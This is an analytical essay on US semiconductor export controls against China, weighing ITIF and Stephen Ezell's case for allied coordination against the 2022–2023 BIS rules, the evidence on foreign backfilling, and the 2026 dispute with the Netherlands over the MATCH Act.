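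The post's main objection is economic. A chip costs billions of dollars to design and bring into production, but each additional unit costs little to make, so lost sales cut deeply into profits. China accounts for about a third of world chip sales and had also retaliated by banning some purchases of Micron's memory chips and restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. ITIF wanted the administration to pause, coordinate with allies, concentrate on machines that China could not soon copy, and relax each control when China came close to matching the product.

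ITIF overstates the cost in its hypothetical of American chipmakers losing a third of their sales. The 2022 rule barred only the most powerful chips, and Chinese customers could still buy most others. The argument is stronger for a company like Nvidia, whose best products BIS restricted.

### The rules of October 2023

Five days after ITIF's post, BIS released two new rules, one for chips and one for equipment. The chip rule closed a gap that Nvidia had used. Nvidia's A100, a chip for training AI models, could perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. It exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions of the 2022 rule. Nvidia then made the A800 for China, which had the same score but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It did not meet the second condition, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence.

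Under the 2023 rule, a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence, whatever the transfer rate, so the A800 was controlled. The Bureau of Industry and Security told one commenter that it had kept the transfer-rate condition, but the revised list entry for these chips does not include it.

BIS also added a threshold for performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could combine several small chips to replace a large one. Suppose three chips each score 1,650 and measure 250 square millimetres. Together they score 4,950, although each is far below 4,800. But each has a density of 6.6, and the new rule controlled chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, by the law firm Wiley, describes a further tier for chips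 with the same minimum score and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. Chips that scored below 4,800 were exempt if their makers did not design or market them for data centres.

The chip controls now applied to many more countries, including those under American arms embargoes, and to companies whose parent was based in one of them. This made it harder for Chinese firms to buy through a subsidiary or reseller abroad.

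The equipment rule added etching, deposition and other tools. Its treatment of etching is close to Ezell's thinking on foreign availability. In 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security had removed a control on one type of etching machine because countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement could supply it. In 2023 the bureau controlled a more precise type and explained that only Wassenaar members made it. It was asking whether anyone outside a group of countries could supply the machine, which Ezell's regime would also need to ask. But the group had not agreed to the control, so a member's companies might still sell the machine to China.

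The rule was least cooperative on lithography. A foreign machine bound for China usually falls under American controls if American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. For certain lithography machines going to advanced factories, BIS cut that share to zero, so a single controlled American part was enough. The Netherlands had joined the controls, but its own rules covered newer immersion machines and left out some older ones. Washington now claimed authority over those as well, so the Dutch did not get to decide how far the controls reached.

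BIS made other concessions to allied companies. One commenter had pointed out that no ally restricted its own citizens' work as the 2022 rule did. BIS responded by exempting Americans who work for companies that are based in the United States or a closely allied country and are not controlled by Chinese owners. The American engineer at the Japanese toolmaker could now repair the machine at SMIC if Japan allowed it. BIS also gave American and allied toolmakers until the end of 2025 to replace certain suppliers in China and other embargoed countries.

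### Ezell's 2024 report

Ezell's August 2024 report for ITIF, *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?*, was published after both rules. He judges that China was about five years behind in high-volume production of the most advanced logic chips. SMIC had been able to make 7-nanometre chips since 2021, but had difficulty producing anything below 28 nanometres in high volume. China was further behind in equipment. Ezell cites one analyst who put the best Chinese machinery at 28 nanometres, compared with 2 nanometres for the leading foreign machines.

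Ezell's recommendations on export controls fit these findings. He wants controls to be either strict and limited to a few products, or focused on "true 'chokepoint technologies'" such as chipmaking equipment. One reason is that American chip companies depend on China for 36 percent of their sales. Like ITIF's earlier figure, this is the total at stake, much more than the rules barred.

Ezell calls it a "canard" that American controls caused China to start building its own chip industry. Beijing had made the industry a priority by the mid-2010s, before the Trump and Biden administrations restricted chip exports. He accepts some evidence that the controls made China's efforts more urgent, and cites a study of American suppliers and their customers as a reason for caution. This middle position is sensible, but it weakens his older warning that controls encourage self-sufficiency, since China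 would have pursued it anyway.

He then repeats his 2020 plan almost unchanged, including its rejection of unilateral controls. His recommendations do not mention the January 2023 understanding, although it was the closest any agreement had come to the regime he wanted. Elsewhere in the report he writes that the United States brokered a deal in June 2023 to restrict Dutch exports of leading-edge EUV machines, but Allen and Benson say that Dutch EUV licences for China ended in 2019. The 2023 controls were important because they added immersion machines, so Ezell gives cooperation among allies too little credit.

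Ezell also wants the United States to "continue to make strong use" of the Entity List, especially against companies that steal intellectual property. The list, kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with his rejection of unilateral controls, because allies have no say in who goes on the list. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, makes that decision. According to BIS, the committee adds organisations by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote.

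A US listing can hurt a company without allied agreement, as happened to Biren, a Chinese designer of AI chips that Ezell discusses in his own report. The United States put Biren on the Entity List in October 2023 and asked TSMC to stop making its chips. Biren turned to SMIC. Ezell writes that the controls slowed the company, but that analysts still expected it to be a serious competitor. The case supports his recommendation but weakens his general argument against acting alone. He could reduce this conflict by returning to his 2020 idea of a joint allied list of companies that have stolen technology.

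### Where the rules and the proposal differ

| | Ezell's proposal | American rules of 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chipmaking countries, together and in advance | American agencies, after consulting allies |
| Which items | A few products, or chokepoints such as chipmaking equipment | AI chips, supercomputer parts, advanced equipment, and other goods for advanced factories |
| Legal instrument | Each member's own law | American law, with reach over foreign goods and Americans abroad; separate Dutch and Japanese controls from 2023 |
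| Licensing | Common policies | American policy on American licences; allies decide their own |
| Review | End a control when foreign competitors sell comparable goods | Regular review, with no automatic end |

The US rules come closest to Ezell's proposal on equipment. By late 2023 the three main toolmaking countries all had controls, each under its own law, covering some of the industry's clearest chokepoints. This is much like the arrangement that Bean and Ezell proposed in 2021, although the United States imposed its own controls before its allies agreed to join, instead of seeking agreement first.

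The US rules and Ezell's proposal are further apart on AI chips. American companies designed the leading chips and TSMC made them, so the foreign direct product rule already covered most of the supply. The most likely replacement was a Chinese chip, from a company such as Huawei or Biren, and an agreement among allies would not have prevented that substitution. Someone who opposes the chip controls therefore cannot rely on Ezell's case for coordination alone, and has to argue that the controls cost too much or achieve too little.

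Common licensing has made the least visible progress of any part of Ezell's plan. Allen and Benson point out that the Dutch government could move from judging applications case by case to presuming refusal without publishing the change. Outsiders then couldn't tell from the two countries' control lists whether the Dutch government would refuse a sale that the US government would refuse.

BIS accepted part of Ezell's principle on reviewing controls. It asked the public for evidence of foreign availability and of what Chinese suppliers could make, and promised to adjust the controls "as warranted". It also narrowed the wording for some deposition machines, from those "capable of" an advanced process to those designed for it, so that the rule would not cover tools for older chips. But a company whose foreign competitor brings out an equivalent machine has no right to have the control lifted,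 and can only submit the evidence and wait for BIS to act.

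## Evidence on lost sales and on allies' willingness to join, 2023 to 2026

Ezell's case depends on two claims: that foreign companies take the sales American companies give up, and that their governments are able and willing to prevent this by adopting controls of their own. If the first claim is true, the second is less likely to be, because the more an ally's companies earn from an American control, the less its government wants to join in.

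### Who took the lost sales

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) measured what happened to American companies when BIS restricted their Chinese customers. They took 732 Chinese organisations from the Entity List and two related lists, and identified 156 American companies that sold to them. They compared these suppliers with others of similar size in the same industry whose customers BIS had not listed.

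After BIS listed a Chinese customer, the affected suppliers' shares fell about 2.5 percent more than market movements would explain. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all suppliers together lost $130 billion. Their revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent, and within three years they had not replaced the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries. They also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, possibly because they feared those customers would pass the goods on.

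Most of these costs would remain if allies imposed the same control. Ezell's argument depends more on who replaced the American suppliers. The listed companies found new Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Their existing suppliers from outside the United States also earned more revenue, especially those in allied countries, but Crosignani and colleagues call this evidence "suggestive". An allied agreement could stop the allied suppliers from gaining, but not the Chinese ones.

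Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), three economists at the European Commission, tested for backfilling more directly in *Throwing sand in the chips*. Using monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024, they compared exports to China of the products Washington had controlled with exports of other products and exports to other destinations. After the American controls, other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66 percent, or about $11.5 billion a year. The EU's rose by 139 percent and Japan's by 65 percent. A stricter test, which allows for wider swings in demand, lowers the estimate of the overall rise to about 37 percent.

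The extra foreign sales look like what Ezell predicted, but they may not have replaced American ones, because Bonnet and colleagues found no significant fall in American equipment exports. Their data also cannot distinguish between types of machine. Much of the European increase probably came from ASML's lithography machines, which have no American equivalent and so did not displace American sales. Chinese factories were also buying early because they expected Dutch and Japanese controls.

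Another weakness of trade statistics is that they record where a machine ships from, not the nationality of the company that sold it. Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, calculated that American toolmakers' sales to China were 1.6 times American equipment exports to China in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. The companies were shipping more from factories abroad and have expanded in Singapore and Malaysia. Some of the 94 percent rise in Singapore's equipment exports may therefore be American sales.

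Company accounts avoid this problem. Allen found that the combined Chinese revenue of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. ASML and the Japanese companies Tokyo Electron and Advantest also did better in China than elsewhere. Until 2024, then, Chinese demand was rising fast enough for both American and foreign toolmakers to grow. American companies may still have lost some sales, and those losses should be easier to see once the stockpiling ends.

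Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Congress in *Export Control Loopholes* (2025) that the United States largely forbids its toolmakers to sell etching, deposition and measuring machines to Chinese firms, while Japan lets Tokyo Electron sell machines that do the same job. He called this "the worst of both worlds" because American firms lose sales and China still gets the technology. Ball gave no sales figures, and he overstated the ban, since American firms could still sell many machines to factories that make older chips. His argument is much stronger for advanced factories, where the American rules are strictest. Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, also argue that foreign toolmakers have used the American controls to win Chinese customers. Their work was partly funded by Applied Materials, which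 competes with those toolmakers.

The evidence of backfilling is weaker still for chips themselves. Bonnet and colleagues estimate that American chip exports to China fell by at least 21 percent, but they found no clear average change in other countries' chip exports. Taiwan's fell by 26 percent, which they attribute to its close ties with the American industry. That drop is also consistent with the reach of the foreign direct product rule. A unilateral control with enough reach over foreign producers seems to have limited backfilling even without matching laws in allied countries.

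### Replacement by Chinese toolmakers

Chinese companies supplied only 9.6 percent of the chipmaking equipment that customers in China bought in 2023, by Allen's figures, though the research firm Bernstein put it at 15 percent. Allen disputes that export controls caused the growth of these companies. Like Ezell in his 2024 report, he points to Beijing's earlier plans. The companies' research spending also grew fast before and after the controls. Allen adds that China came to dominate solar cells, and the machines for making them, without any American controls.

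Allen does accept that American restrictions made Chinese companies keener to buy at home. In 2019 the memory chipmaker YMTC began removing American suppliers because it feared future controls, although no significant American control applied to it yet. The effort occupied more than 800 people. But he argues that a company can want a domestic supplier without having one that can do the work.

Newer figures make his position harder to defend. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese-made equipment rose from 25 percent of China's market in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025. Its share was between 10 and 15 percent before the allies tightened their controls. The rise may partly reflect the end of stockpiling, since the domestic share goes up when factories buy fewer foreign machines. Even so, the share rose quickly after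 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had all imposed controls.

### ITIF's model of a complete break

Trelysa Long's November 2025 report for ITIF, ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*, estimates who would gain if American companies stopped selling any chips to China. The scenario is hypothetical, and much more drastic than the actual controls. It concerns chips and not the machines that make them. In the first year, American companies would lose $76.7 billion of sales:

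| Companies from | Gain, in billions of dollars | Share of American loss |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 20.6 | 27% |
| European Union | 15.3 | 20% |
| Taiwan | 14.1 | 18% |
| Japan | 12.3 | 16% |
| China | 9.1 | 12% |
| Other countries | 5.3 | 7% |

Companies from South Korea, the EU, Taiwan and Japan would gain $62.3 billion, or 81 percent of what American companies would lose. If their governments joined the ban, most of the replacement supply would disappear.

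But the model assumes backfilling, so its results cannot be evidence that backfilling would happen. For each type of chip, Long removes the American companies from the world market and divides their lost Chinese sales among the remaining companies in proportion to their existing shares. If South Korean and Japanese companies each had 40 percent of a market and American companies had 20 percent, the model would give each foreign group half of the lost American sales. The 81 percent is close to the 85 percent that follows from Ezell's 2019 sales figures because both reflect existing market shares.

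Two of Long's assumptions probably make her estimate of the allies' gains too high. She assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule, which could stop TSMC and others from filling the gap left by American companies. She also gives Chinese companies no advantage at home, though the listed companies in the study by Crosignani and colleagues turned to Chinese suppliers. The model is more useful for showing which allies would be most tempted to stay out of joint controls. South Korea would gain the most, mainly from memory chips, and was also the major chipmaking ally that stayed out of the 2023 understanding on equipment.

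### What allied law allows

In his 2020 plan, Ezell assumed that most participating countries would need new laws before they could take part. Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston surveyed most of these countries' laws for CSIS in March 2025 and found this assumption about half right. Allies can generally add items to their own control lists, as Japan did with its 2023 equipment controls under a law first passed in 1949. Their other legal powers to control exports are mostly missing or narrow.

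| Power | United States | Allies in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control an item that no regime lists | Yes | Generally yes |
| Restrict sales to a named company | Entity List | EU only through sanctions; narrower powers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Restrict an unlisted item because of its use | Includes making advanced chips in China | Mostly weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
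| Restrict citizens' services | Includes helping to make advanced chips in China | Weapons of mass destruction only; South Korea and Taiwan limit some chip work under other laws |
| Control goods made abroad | Foreign direct product rule | No real equivalent |

Wolf told the Senate in 2023 that Japanese and Dutch companies would still be able to sell China items and services that their American competitors could not. Allied controls can also fail when they don't cover companies' operations abroad. When Japan restricted chemicals for South Korea's chipmakers in 2019, Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which made the controls much less effective.

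Allen and Goldston add that governments need the will to act and enough staff to enforce the rules, as well as legal powers. Japan and the Netherlands had the power to control equipment before they used it. In June and July 2023, after both governments had announced their plans but before the Dutch rules took effect, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Fear of such stockpiling was one reason Washington moved first in 2022. Stockpiling is also a serious problem for Ezell's wish that allies agree before imposing controls, because negotiations among seven governments would be hard to keep secret.

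### Why allies hold back

In ITIF's *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* (2026), Ezell and three colleagues compare the allies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting although all would gain by cooperating. Suppose American and Japanese toolmakers each earn $5 billion a year in China, and each government thinks a joint control would be worth $6 billion to its security. Both countries gain if both stop selling. But if the United States stops alone, Japanese companies might earn $9 billion, so Japan does $3 billion better by continuing to sell. To get Japan to join, Washington has to offer it something worth more than $3 billion or threaten it with a loss of that size.

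The allies have faced a choice like this before, in the Cold War committee CoCom. Atkinson and colleagues at ITIF write that many of CoCom's 17 members did not comply fully, but that it still worked much better than today's informal arrangements. They think China is a harder target. It can make more of its own substitutes, and its share of the world economy is twice what the Soviet Union's was in the early 1970s. Chinese companies also take world markets from Western ones, which Soviet companies were unlikely to do. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) notes reasons for hope in the chip industry, since the main suppliers are among America's closest allies. But CoCom's history suggests that even close allies cheat, and they now have more sales to lose.

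China can also punish a government that joins the controls. Its ambassador to the Netherlands warned in 2022 that China "won't just swallow this". CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* also reports that critics in allied countries worried that the Biden administration had stretched the meaning of national security so far that the controls would keep growing.

Washington has since made its request to allies harder to defend. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 and H200 AI chips to China. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) describes the administration as far more open to such sales than Biden was. A Dutch minister might reasonably ask why ASML should give up selling China the machines that make AI chips while Nvidia sells the chips there, and could easily conclude that the controls protect Nvidia's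 Chinese market. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States must offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies if it wants their cooperation to last.

### The dispute over older lithography machines

The main dispute in 2026 is over immersion lithography machines, the generation before EUV. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, argues that China's several hundred deep ultraviolet machines, a class that includes the immersion type, will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end logic chips in 2026 for Huawei to package into AI processors. AEI wants the United States and its allies to go much further in restricting both the purchase and the upgrading of these machines. Ball similarly complains that the Dutch let some Chinese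 firms buy certain immersion machines for older chips, and that the buyers then stockpile them or move them to advanced production lines.

This call for broader and stricter rules is partly consistent with Ezell's view, because ASML makes nearly all of these machines, which puts them close to the chokepoint technology he wants allies to control. Dividing the cost is harder. No American company sells immersion machines, so the Netherlands would bear almost all of the direct cost.

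There is also disagreement about how urgent this is. In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) said that China's best AI chips were "falling further behind" America's, in significant part because of American and allied controls. That is compatible with AEI's warning, since China can make more chips while the best American ones pull further ahead. But it suggests that the existing controls are more effective than AEI's word "loophole" implies.

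Ball wanted Washington to try diplomacy first and to use the foreign direct product rule if diplomacy soon failed. The Biden administration had already combined the two approaches in December 2024, when it extended the rule to foreign machines containing any American chip while leaving room to exempt countries that adopt equivalent controls. Senators from both parties proposed a tougher version of this policy in April 2026, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would give allies 150 days to match American controls on immersion machines and on support for those already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). If allies did not do so, the Commerce Department would have to extend the American controls to their equipment.

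By late November the bill's supporters had attached it to the annual defence bill, which made it more likely to pass. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament, "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it" (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) reports that, if the bill becomes law, his government plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and to ask Washington not to enforce it. Xinhua and the Global Times, which published Ma's article, are Chinese state media and have an interest in playing up the quarrel, but the Dutch and European officials made these objections in public.

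On 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also said that Europe's controls had no leakage, which is hard to reconcile with Ball's account. Two days later, according to Chen's *US bid to extend China tech curbs* (2026), the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and promised to raise it with the Americans at the G20 summit in Miami.

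The MATCH Act is the threatened loss in the prisoner's dilemma. The threat could work because ASML depends on American parts and technology. But it has also turned a disagreement with one government into a dispute with several, including Germany, where ASML buys its lenses and lasers. Šefčovič's offer to deepen coordination "on an equal footing" is close to what Ezell has asked for since 2020. The offer would mean more if the EU said which additional machines it would restrict.

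### Ezell's proposals of 2026

Ezell's recent work treats these problems as part of a larger economic contest with China. In its March 2026 report, ITIF recommends "a modern-day version of COCOM" and says that allies who agree to limit exports often "turn a blind eye" when their companies sell anyway. ITIF would allow an American control only if the Commerce Department is certain that China cannot get similar technology at home or from another country. Testing for foreign availability is sensible, but requiring certainty would rule out nearly every control. The test also lets the United States act alone when it is the only supplier, which Ezell's 2020 plan did not clearly allow.

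The report uses Huawei as its main example. It estimates that American companies lost more than $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024, while Huawei's share of the world market for telecoms equipment rose from 29 percent in early 2018 to 31 percent by 2024. It concludes that the controls "backfired", a much harsher verdict than Ezell's in 2021 on the restrictions on Huawei's chip supply. Telecoms sales are a poor measure of whether the controls held back Huawei's chips.

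Balbontin and Ezell took a stricter position on acting alone in *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 6* (July 2026). They propose binding "Strategic Techno-Economic Agreements", whose members would impose export controls jointly or not at all, and only on technological chokepoints. As evidence of backfilling, they cite Teradyne, an American maker of chip-testing equipment that lost Huawei's business to a Japanese competitor. They concede that such cases "were exceptions", an important admission because their argument depends on them.

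The new proposal supplies the bargain that was missing in 2020, since members that accept all the commitments, including the export controls, would trade with the United States without tariffs. Balbontin and Ezell criticise Trump for failing to distinguish allies from adversaries in trade policy. They object in particular to an American investigation, announced in February 2026, into excess manufacturing capacity in 16 economies, including China but also the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They want Washington to invite its allies to investigate China with it instead. Their point also applies to export controls, because a government defending itself against American trade measures has less reason to give up sales at America's request.

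But the requirements for membership are demanding. The agreements would have at least 15 parts, and members would have to end taxes on digital services, coordinate antitrust policy and let the others review their trade agreements with China. A country that wanted to join only the export controls might still face tariffs. The three main toolmaking countries reached their 2023 understanding without any of these requirements, and another narrow deal on machines and servicing would probably be quicker to reach.

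Balbontin and Ezell's stated purpose, to strengthen allied industries and weaken China's, could also cause legal problems. The Dutch government based its equipment controls on an EU provision about public security, which would be difficult to use for a control openly meant to hold back a commercial competitor.

The tariff reward also might not reach the Netherlands, the country that has to be persuaded. The EU sets tariffs for all its members, while the Dutch government decides whether ASML may export a machine. Under Ezell's bargain, the Netherlands would give up most of the sales but share the reward with exporters in the 26 other EU countries.
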